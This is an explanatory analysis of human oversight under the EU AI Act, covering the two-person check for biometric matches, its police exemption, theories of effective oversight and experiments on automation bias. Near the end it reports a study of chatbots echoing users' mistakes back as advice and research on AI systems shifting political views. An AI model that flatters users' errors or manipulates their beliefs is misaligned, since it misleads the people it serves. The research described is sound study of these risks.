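This minimum does not include each reviewer's verdict, the time she spent on it or the order of the checks. If the operator and her colleague each click "confirm" within two seconds, the required record could look the same as if they had studied the pictures for ten minutes. It also omits input data from searches without a match, so an inspector could not use it to find people the system had missed. Vendors can record more, and they have good reason to if they want to prove that their measures work.

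### What two reviewers catch: an illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical season, the stadium's software raises 1,000 false alerts, in which the person on the footage is not the person in the database. Each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of them, so one reviewer working alone would confirm 300 innocent people as offenders.

If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false alerts, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that both confirm the same false alert is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Of 1,000 false alerts, 90 would get through instead of 300, so the second check would remove 70 per cent of the first reviewer's mistakes.

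Reviewers who look at the same pictures will often make the same mistakes, however. The correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly their mistakes coincide. At 0 they coincide only by chance, and at 1 both reviewers go wrong on exactly the same alerts. If each errs with probability p, the chance that both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The term p² is the chance that both people make a mistake if their mistakes are independent. The rest is the covariance of the two mistakes, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the sum is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, so 195 of every 1,000 false alerts get through. When the operator wrongly confirms a match, her colleague also wrongly confirms it in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent if their mistakes were independent.

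The rule also leads to more correct matches being rejected. Suppose that the software also raises 200 correct alerts, and that each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. One reviewer working alone loses 20 matches. When two must confirm, a match is lost if either rejects it, so the share lost is 10 per cent plus 10 per cent, minus the share that both reject. If their errors are independent, both reject 1 per cent, and the pair loses 19 per cent, or 38 matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives a joint rejection rate of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, and the pair loses 14.5 per cent, or 29 matches.

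| | One reviewer | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts confirmed, of 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 195 |
| True matches lost, of 200 | 20 | 38 | 29 |
| Confirmed matches that are wrong | 63% | 36% | 53% |

Correlation makes the pair behave more like one person, which reduces both the protection and the drawbacks of a second check. In this example, more than half of the people the correlated pair confirms are still misidentified.

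Some correlation would remain even if the reviewers were kept apart, because some alerts are harder than others. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 false alerts involve close lookalikes, whom any reviewer wrongly confirms 90 per cent of the time, and that the other 750 are easy, with an error rate of 10 per cent. Each reviewer still wrongly confirms 300 in total (225 plus 75). Two reviewers who never speak to each other would both confirm about 203 of the lookalikes and 7 or 8 of the others, 210 altogether, which gives a correlation of 0.57. Face recognition is likely to produce this pattern, since the software raises an alert because two faces look alike. Other evidence, such as the man's height or a ticket record that puts him in a different stand, might help more than another reviewer looking at the same two pictures.

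The calculation also assumes that people are as careful in pairs as they are alone. If each reviewer relied on the other and wrongly confirmed 45 per cent of false alerts instead of 30, a pair with a correlation of 0.5 would let 326 through, more than a single careful reviewer would alone. Experiments with pairs are needed to show how much reviewers rely on each other in this way in practice.

Since the rule requires confirmation by "at least two" people, a company could respond to a rejection by asking a third person and acting if two of the three confirm. The text does not clearly forbid this. With independent reviewers and an error rate of 30 per cent, 216 false alerts would then get through instead of 90.

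### The exemption

Systems used in policing, migration, border control or asylum are exempt only if EU or national law treats the two-person rule as "disproportionate". A police chief presumably cannot waive it by internal order. Without such a law, the police need two reviewers, as the stadium company does.

The Act does not define when requiring two reviewers is disproportionate. A national parliament could exempt only urgent searches or every search by every police force. Article 14(5) does not require it to add another check or inform the Commission, so the rules may differ between member states, and people would have to check each country's police and migration laws to find them.

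It is also unclear whether an exempt authority needs even one reviewer. The exemption lifts the requirement for "a separate verification by at least two natural persons". Read literally, this leaves no duty to verify under paragraph 5, which does not separately require a check by one person. A defence lawyer might argue that the exemption removes only the second person. On either reading, the other paragraphs of Article 14 would still apply, and the authority would still have to assign competent overseers under Article 26(2). The Act does not apply to national security, so an intelligence service acting for that purpose needs no exemption.

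### How the exemption entered the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no exemption. It required at least two people to verify and confirm an identification, but they did not have to do so separately or have any particular skills. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares the negotiating texts side by side and shows what each institution then wanted to change.

The governments added the exemption. In October 2022, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a compromise text by the Czech presidency, extended an exception from the "4-eyes principle" "also to law enforcement and immigration authorities". The word "also" implies that an earlier draft already had a narrower exception. In the version that ministers approved on 6 December 2022, the exemption covered law enforcement, migration, border control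 and asylum. That version also added the word "separately", which made the rule stricter for those still bound by it. In its cover note, the Council explained the law enforcement changes in general as giving those authorities an "appropriate level of flexibility", subject to safeguards.

The October text also restored the word "remote", because governments had realised that fingerprint systems would otherwise fall under the Act's biometric rules. An earlier presidency had removed the word as confusing, according to *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*, a trade press report in Biometric Update. Without the word, the two-person rule might have covered an ordinary fingerprint search.

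The European Parliament's version of June 2023 had no exemption, and added a requirement that the reviewers have the necessary competence, training and authority. It also wanted providers to ensure that overseers were specifically made aware of "automation or confirmation bias". A reviewer who already knows her colleague's verdict is clearly at risk of confirmation bias.

Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a law firm's copy of the text as it stood on 21 January 2024, combines Parliament's requirements for reviewers with the Council's word "separately" and its exemption. It omits Parliament's separate duty on automation and confirmation bias. The duty to log who verified a result is unchanged from the Commission's proposal.

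In another note under the same title, written that month for the member states' ambassadors, the presidency of the Council of the European Union reported that the deal kept all the law enforcement exceptions in the Council's latest negotiating mandate. In return, governments had to accept data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions, as the supervisors of high-risk AI in policing. Those supervisors could be important in a country that uses the exemption, because they would have to judge whether the remaining oversight is effective.

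### Articles 5 and 26(10)

Police who use remote biometric identification must also follow other rules, which depend on when the search takes place. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that real-time systems capture and compare faces live, while "post" systems search material recorded earlier, such as CCTV footage.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that Article 5's ban on real-time use applies only if four conditions hold together: the system performs remote biometric identification, it works in real time, the space is open to the public, and the purpose is law enforcement. Recital 33, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out three exceptions: police may use these systems to search for missing people and certain victims of crime, to respond to certain threats to life or of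 a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, normally in advance, though police may start without it in justified urgent cases, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35* page.

Article 26(10) covers police searches of recorded material. Under the compromise described in the presidency's note of January 2024, the police must ask a judge or an administrative authority for authorisation before the search or within 48 hours, and may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. The final article waives authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect on the basis of objective facts linked to the offence. Running a still from a robbery through a database of earlier offenders may well fall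 under that exception.

Authorisation cannot replace the reviewers in a country that exempts its police from the two-person check, because a lawful search can still identify the wrong person. A judge decides whether the police may search for someone, usually before there is any match to review. The reviewers then decide whether the person in the footage is the person in the database.

Even where the exemption applies, Articles 5 and 26(10) still prohibit police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. But they do not specify how many people must look at the match or what they must do, so this protection has the same weakness as Article 22 of the GDPR. An officer who glances at two photographs and agrees with the software has formally not relied solely on the output.

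### Is the exemption justified?

The case for the two-person rule is that a false match can seriously harm an innocent person. Recital 73 bases the rule on the significant consequences of an incorrect match, and the European Commission's *Recital 32* page warns that technical inaccuracies can produce biased and discriminatory results. If a system makes more mistakes with some groups, people in those groups will have to explain themselves more often. The check comes before the deployer acts, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

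Critics object that the exemption may remove the check where it matters most. A stadium company can ban a man from football, but the police can arrest him and a border officer can turn him away. Four of the seven in-scope examples on the Commission's Biometrics page involve finding suspects or offenders. These examples don't show how many systems are in use, but they suggest that police work is a central case for the rule. If a country used the exemption in full, its public broadcaster would need two people to confirm that a politician appears in an old news clip, while its police could act on the view of one officer.

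Governments can reasonably defend the exemption when time is short. If a live camera picks out a man suspected of abducting a child, waiting for a second reviewer may mean losing him, and a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. Searches of recorded footage are less urgent, since a detective who has waited two days for the recording can usually wait another hour for a colleague. The exemption does not distinguish between live identification and searches of recorded footage.

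Recital 73 also weakens the claim that the rule is disproportionate. The operator can be one of the two reviewers, the other may work for a different organisation, and a log entry can serve as the record. The border post could send the pictures to a colleague at headquarters. For most searches, then, the police would need a few minutes of one more person's time.

A narrower exemption could have let an officer act alone only when delay would put someone in danger, and required another person to check the match soon afterwards. The Act already uses this approach for authorisations, which police can obtain up to 48 hours after a search of recorded footage. A national parliament that finds the two-person rule too burdensome could still write its own exemption that way.

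## Theories of when human oversight works

Article 14(5) sets how many people must check a face match, but Article 14 does not define "effective" oversight. Some researchers have tried to define it by listing what an overseer needs. Others doubt that any list would help, because they think the law gives people a job they cannot do.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. Article 14(2) has the same aim. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

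- **Causal power** means that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The recruiter has it if the applicant she moves up from 212th place actually gets an interview. If head office restores the software's ranking overnight, her override button is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access** means that she knows enough about the situation to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. She does not need perfect knowledge.
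- **Self-control** means that she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can boredom. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails. A worker who hits a stop button by reflex still has self-control.
- **Fitting intentions** means that she wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist official who overrides a university's admissions software whenever it ranks people of colour highly has the other three conditions and uses them to do harm.

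Intentions can also be unfitting without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. If correcting an unfair ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict.

Competence works through these conditions, so it is not a separate one. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is "sufficient" depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues do not set a threshold, so a court that adopted their definition would still have to decide how much is enough.

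Sterz and colleagues also compare the conditions with the Act. The table follows their comparison but adds the link between "necessary support" and self-control.

| Condition | Related duties in the Act | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to override and to stop the system, Article 14(4)(d) and (e); authority, Article 26(2) | Whether managers accept overrides |
| Epistemic access | Understanding, awareness of automation bias and correct interpretation, Article 14(4)(a) to (c); competence and training, Article 26(2) | Whether she can check the data that went into the output |
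| Self-control | Freedom to reject an output, Article 14(4)(d); awareness of automation bias, (b); necessary support, Article 26(2) | Workload, fatigue and boredom |
| Fitting intentions | Almost nothing direct | Targets, conflicting roles and prejudice |

The Act regulates what companies do, so it largely leaves out intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that its large fines encourage good behaviour, but the vendor and the retail chain pay those fines, so the fines affect the recruiter's motives only through her employer.

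The gap is wider than the table suggests. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. Five are features of the system's design, such as intervention options and understandable outputs, and their chart links none of these five to self-control or fitting intentions. It links those to training, motivation and well-designed jobs, which depend mostly on the employer. If the chart is right, Article 14, as a duty about design, can secure at most half of what an overseer needs. But Sterz and colleagues based the chart on reasoning, and they say parts of it need empirical research. A vendor could also build in some measures that they class as environmental, such as hiding a score until the recruiter has formed her own view.

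The chart lists accountability as both a help and a hindrance. A recruiter who must justify her decisions may read CVs more carefully. But if she has to file a report only when she overrules the software, agreeing with it becomes the easier choice.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and theories of work, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions. It suggests that they could make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying.

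### Oversight in several layers

Even a well-placed overseer sees only one case at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes oversight as the work of several people, each watching the system at a different level. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

They illustrate it with software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The software transcribes what applicants say, and it makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, especially if English is not the applicant's first language. Three groups oversee it:

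- In *real-time oversight*, a hiring manager checks individual interviews, with the help of a tool that warns of transcription errors. She can ignore a score and assess the applicant herself.
- In *systemic oversight*, a technician follows the scores of different groups over time and can stop the scoring.
- In *compliance oversight*, compliance officers judge whether the problems that others report amount to unfair treatment. They can also stop the scoring and propose remedies.

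A few points lost to a bad transcript may go unnoticed in one interview, but a gap between native and non-native speakers may be obvious across a thousand interviews. This matters because the five capabilities in Article 14 mostly describe a person in front of a system. The retail chain's duty to monitor the software under Article 26 comes closer to systemic oversight, although the article does not require the chain to compare groups of speakers.

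Gaube and colleagues also break each overseer's task into steps. To notice a problem, she must have the relevant information, detect it among everything else on the screen and interpret it correctly. To correct the problem, she must be capable of acting, and a suitable intervention must be feasible. Suppose the CV software cannot read a scanned diploma and gives the applicant a low score. The recruiter needs a sign that the software could not read the diploma, must notice it on the 300th CV, and must realise that it makes the score unreliable. She then needs permission to disregard the score and time to read the scan. If she completes each of these five steps 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, she corrects only 59 per cent of such errors (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

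The two accounts also define effectiveness differently. Sterz and colleagues ask whether a person is in a position to reduce risk, which an employer can partly check beforehand by looking at the person's authority, training and workload. Gaube and colleagues ask whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, which requires data on outcomes. They distinguish three levels of ambition: the person takes over when the system fails, the person also detects its errors, or the person and the system together do better than either alone. Article 14 does not specify which level counts as effective.

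The framework includes a template for documenting who oversees what, which its designers tried out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that responsibility could become blurred between two designated overseers. Nobody measured whether filling in the template reduced any harm.

### Green's critique

Both accounts assume that people can oversee AI systems under the right conditions, which Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, guidelines and the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

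According to Green, even the most demanding of these policies have requirements that do not work. Overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it, which is close to what Article 14(4) requires. Green argues that officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree with the algorithm but tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify outputs.

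Green takes a deeper reason from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organisation installs a machine because it does a job better than a person, then tells the same person to check the machine. Judging a prediction may be harder than making one. Gaube and colleagues add that people who rely on AI may gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee it. The problem is greater for some tasks than for others. A recruiter may be worse than the software at predicting who will stay for five years but still able to see that it has attached the wrong CV to an application.

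Green's other objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have examined more closely whether it was good enough.

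This objection would hold even if overseers caught many errors. Suppose the recruiter, working without software, misjudges 20 of 400 applicants. The software misjudges 40, and she corrects 15 of them, leaving 25. Her corrections help, but applicants would have been better off if the chain had never bought the software. If the chain bought it only because a person would be checking it, the oversight did harm overall.

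Green's evidence for this is weaker than his evidence about human error. He shows that agencies and developers defend controversial tools by pointing to human discretion, but this does not prove that they would have abandoned the tools without it.

### Institutional oversight

Green would keep people involved in decisions but require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first check whether the use is so harmful that no safeguard could make it acceptable. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Only people should decide when the need for discretion is high and the algorithm is poor. A good algorithm can have the larger role in decisions where discretion matters little. In mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless tests show that it improves their decisions.

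Those tests would examine people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish its justification, need approval from the public or a democratically accountable body, and keep monitoring the system afterwards. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

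This reverses the burden of proof. Green found no policy that required agencies to test people together with an algorithm before using the algorithm. The testing duty in Article 9 of the final Act does not clearly require such tests either.

Public approval would not transfer easily to private employers, since a retail chain has no city council to ask. Testing would transfer easily, though a small shop could hardly run laboratory trials and would need a vendor to run one for all its customers. The results might still mislead a customer that gives its recruiters half as much time as the trial did.

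### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when oversight fails, the blame often falls on a person who had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

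The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a closer parallel to Article 14. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned. Similarly, if a vendor can prove compliance by providing a working override button, every unfair rejection may look like the recruiter's failure to press it.

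Elish also discusses a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the overdoses. Elish concludes that crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident, and that what the operator could see and do also matters. This is a problem for Article 14(4), because a visible chance to intervene makes an overseer easier to blame.

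A few chosen accidents cannot show how common this is. Operators may also be at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, media coverage quickly turned to the safety driver, although the car's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was running. But investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone.

The recruiter does not face the Act's fines, but her employer can still discipline her. Green recounts that after the Detroit police arrested an innocent man based on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

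Sterz and colleagues offer a test of whether such blame is fair. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Overseers seem to sense when these conditions are missing. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment ending in a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Unlike Elish's cases, which concern whom others blame, this finding concerns how responsible people feel.

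### Mistaken assumptions and institutionalised distrust

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two concern the technology, seven the interaction between people and systems, and three the behaviour of overseers. Several of the twelve closely match the four conditions.

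One condition is causal power, meaning that overseers have the means to override the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Staff were formally allowed to change the category, but they lacked causal power in practice because they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

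Another condition for effective oversight is that overseers have fitting intentions. Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme of 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax and welfare records and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

A third assumption is that a system will hand over to a person when it meets a case it cannot handle, but it may not detect such cases. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it decided alone. This is practical advice, and the EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation. Its examples, drawn from press reports and research, show that each assumption can fail but not how often.

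Johann Laux, who later analysed the automation-bias clause with Ruschemeier, proposes to plan for such failures. His idea of "institutionalised distrust" comes from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that officials may err or serve themselves, and by building in checks such as elections and courts. As the EDPS summarises them, Laux has six principles for overseeing AI:

- Organisations justify in writing why they need the system.
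- Overseers such as auditors serve limited terms or rotate.
- Several people or bodies decide together.
- Each institution has a narrow remit, so that none monopolises the decisions.
- Affected people can challenge public and private organisations in court.
- Organisations disclose how oversight works, whether AI assists it and how it performed in tests.

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) is a small example of deciding together. Unlike the rest of Article 14, these principles do not rely on each overseer's good intentions, but they could still fail where a whole organisation shares the same bias. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which overseers were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than discriminatory ones and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Laux himself says distrust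 would not guarantee risk-free AI.

### The defence of human oversight

Defenders of oversight can accept much of this, but their most direct reply is that people do catch some errors. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified automated systems' mistakes, and Green concedes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. A partial safeguard can be worth having as long as it does not introduce more errors than it removes and nobody uses it to excuse a bad system.

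People can also listen to an applicant explain, for example, that she spent a three-year gap in her CV caring for her father, which a score based on her employment history may not reflect. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement. But Article 14 gives applicants no right to speak to the overseer. Green points out that where other laws let people request a human review afterwards, the burden falls on those the decision has already harmed.

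Another argument is that someone must answer for the outcome. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. But this does not mean that the recruiter should be the one to answer, because the manager who bought the software and set her deadline can do so too. The account by Sterz and colleagues allows several people to share responsibility.

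The strongest reply to the complaint that lawmakers rely on overseers to rescue bad systems is probably that Article 14 was never meant to work alone. It applies alongside duties on risk management and testing, and the EDPS likewise describes oversight as one of several complementary measures. This reply holds only as long as the other duties do not weaken because a person is present. They can weaken under the Article 6(3) exemption that depends on "proper human review", and Green's concern about legitimising systems applies directly there.

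### Claims that evidence can test

Much of this disagreement is about facts:

- Green claims that over-reliance survives warnings and training. Experiments can compare how many wrong outputs trained and untrained people accept.
- He also claims that people override algorithms in the wrong cases. Testing this requires counting the correct outputs they reject as well as the errors they catch.
- Sterz and colleagues expect time pressure to weaken oversight, and they expect people to judge better if they form a view before seeing the output. Researchers can vary both.
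- Laux's case for collective decisions depends partly on whether a second person really adds a separate judgement.
- The EDPS's examples suggest that overseers rarely use a formal power that their managers discourage. Records from workplaces can show how often they use it.

It is much harder to test whether the promise of oversight leads organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise reject, because that requires knowing what they would have done without that promise. Some objections do not depend on evidence about overseers. Green, for example, thinks police facial recognition would be unjust even if it were accurate and officers caught every false match.

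## Experiments on training and warnings about automation bias

Experimenters can test Green's claim that over-reliance survives training and warnings by giving people a decision aid that is usually right but includes some deliberate errors. The result matters for Article 14(4)(b) because if knowing about the bias were enough to protect the recruiter, it would make little difference whether a court chose the weak or the strong reading.

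### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early work came from the psychologists Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, of NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes their usual set-up. Students used a joystick to track a moving target on a screen, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told the students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the right choice was clear whenever the aid disagreed with them.

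In one experiment, 40 students worked with an automated aid and 40 without it. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for the others. The aid also gave six wrong directions. Students who had it followed 3.92 of these on average, and almost a quarter followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent.

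These students had received the kind of notice that a vendor might print in a manual ("the system can make mistakes"), and they believed it. They still followed about two-thirds of the wrong directions. But students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 against 84 for those without it. An aid can cause new mistakes and still be worth having, so the seeded errors alone are not enough to judge oversight.

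A second experiment tested training with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Skitka's group gave them one of three sets of instructions, and half also saw the word "Verify" next to every direction from the aid. The experiment again included six unannounced events and six wrong directions.

| Training | What the students learned | Wrong directions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
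| Verification | They must check every direction | 3.31 |
| Automation bias | People over-rely on aids and make omission and commission errors as a result; they must check every direction | 2.59 |

The training about automation bias cut the share of wrong directions that students followed from 64 to 43 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Neither the order to verify by itself nor the word on the screen had a significant effect. Since the third group received the same order as the second, the explanation of how people go wrong seems to have caused the improvement.

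The training did not significantly reduce omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whichever instructions they received. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka and colleagues, reports the same result in a journal, apparently from the same experiment. A 1998 conference report of related work gives the opposite result, with fewer omission errors among trained students. The NASA report gives the group averages for commission errors and agrees with the journal abstract, so their version is better supported. The conference report may concern a different experiment, as the group ran several.

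A plausible reason awareness would help with wrong directions but not with missed events is that a wrong direction appears on the screen, which can prompt the student to remember the training and look at the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so she would have to keep watching all the gauges while steering. Similarly, a recruiter who knows about automation bias might stop at a surprisingly high score and open the CV. To catch inconsistent dates that the software failed to mark, she would have to check the dates on every CV, and the software would then save her very little time.

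However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on omissions, because only about 32 individuals or pairs received each kind of training.

Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error. One student acted as pilot, did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped to watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka had thought that a second person might catch more, but also that "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group, might have the opposite effect. The result suggests that a colleague's mere presence may not reduce errors, but it does not settle the value of the two-person rule in Article 14(5). The students shared a display and only one of them could act, whereas the Act requires two separate verifications.

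The test also came very soon after the training. The students heard about automation bias, had a five-minute practice session and then flew. Article 14(4)(b) requires overseers to be able to "remain" aware of this bias, so a more relevant measure would be how many wrong directions the same students followed six months later, which the experiment did not measure.

### Professional pilots and accountability

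In *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues repeated the test with professional aircrews. Neither automation-bias training nor display prompts had any effect. The best predictors of a crew's performance were how it did on a comparison flight and how important the event was. Training that works on students in a laboratory may therefore do nothing for professionals, who bring their own habits to the cockpit. The crews made errors much as solo pilots had in earlier work, but Skitka notes in her NASA report that the simulation had no solo group for comparison.

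One of the seeded events was a false engine fire alarm. Pilots in earlier experiments had followed the false alarm and afterwards "remembered" other signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier and colleagues found the same phantom memories in crews. An inspector who asks a recruiter why she agreed with a score could face a similar problem, because the recruiter might sincerely recall weaknesses in a CV that were not there. A note written before she sees the score would be better evidence than her later account.

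Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998) tested the effect of accountability by having airline pilots fly simulated routes and making some of them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. But in both groups, pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. A student experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gives firmer support for the idea that accountability reduces errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors than others.

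In Skitka's NASA report, students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong directions (r = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

The students did better when they were held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. The retail chain should not expect the same benefit from a rule that requires the recruiter to justify only her overrides.

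### Experiencing a failure

Another way to teach people about automation bias is to have them experience system failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced the aid missing a fault, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

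Participants who had experienced misses watched the alarms more closely afterwards and made fewer omission errors. They did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully, and made as many commission errors as the others. This is almost the reverse of Skitka's result, in which an explanation reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

The two experiments suggest that people learn fairly narrowly from failures. Bahner's participants learned to distrust the function that had failed, but not the other one. If people generally learn this way, the vendor's training for recruiters would need examples of both kinds of failure: CVs with problems that the software does not mark, and high scores for applicants who clearly lack a required licence. Telling recruiters that the software "can make errors" nominally covers both, but the less successful group in Bahner's experiment heard roughly the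 same thing. There were 24 participants in all, so this idea is promising but not established.

The timing of a failure also matters. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that failures affect people's reliance on an aid more than good experiences do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found stronger effects after failures in *Misuse of automation*, a study that varied how long people had used an aid before it first failed. A recruiter who meets a few planted failures in her first week may therefore stay alert for a while, even though the software is nearly always right after that. She may also reject correct outputs, and none of these findings shows that people who have seen a failure reject only the outputs they should.

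### Can training prevent the bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency (insufficient monitoring of an automated system when other tasks compete for attention).

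The conclusion is right if "prevented" means eliminated. Skitka's best-trained students still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directions, even though they knew what the error was called and how to avoid it. The middle reading of Article 14(4)(b) depends on whether people can know about the bias and still succumb to it, and this result shows that they can, within minutes.

But the conclusion is too strong if it means that training is useless, because the same students followed a third fewer wrong directions than those with normal training. A vendor that could reduce a risk by a third with a short explanation would struggle to argue that providing one was disproportionate.

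Later work mostly supports this more moderate view. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied a newer problem, in which a chatbot picks up the user's mistake and returns it as advice. Sixty people ranked items by usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, before and after training in writing prompts. After the training, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice. Users' errors still affected its answers, though, and the researchers doubt that training is enough. A recruiter who asks a chatbot whether she was right to reject a candidate could likewise have her own mistake returned as advice.

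The most encouraging result comes from research on political persuasion rather than automation bias. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in total, some of whom read a short warning before an AI system tried to change their political views. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 37 to 60). The effect did not differ significantly between topics.

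A short warning can therefore have a large effect, at least when people read it just before the AI system starts arguing. The findings apply less well to Article 14 for two reasons. People who expect manipulation have a reason to resist, whereas the recruiter's software is supposed to help her. The experiments also measured how far people's attitudes moved, so a participant who dismissed a sound argument counted as protected, although in human oversight that would be overcorrection.

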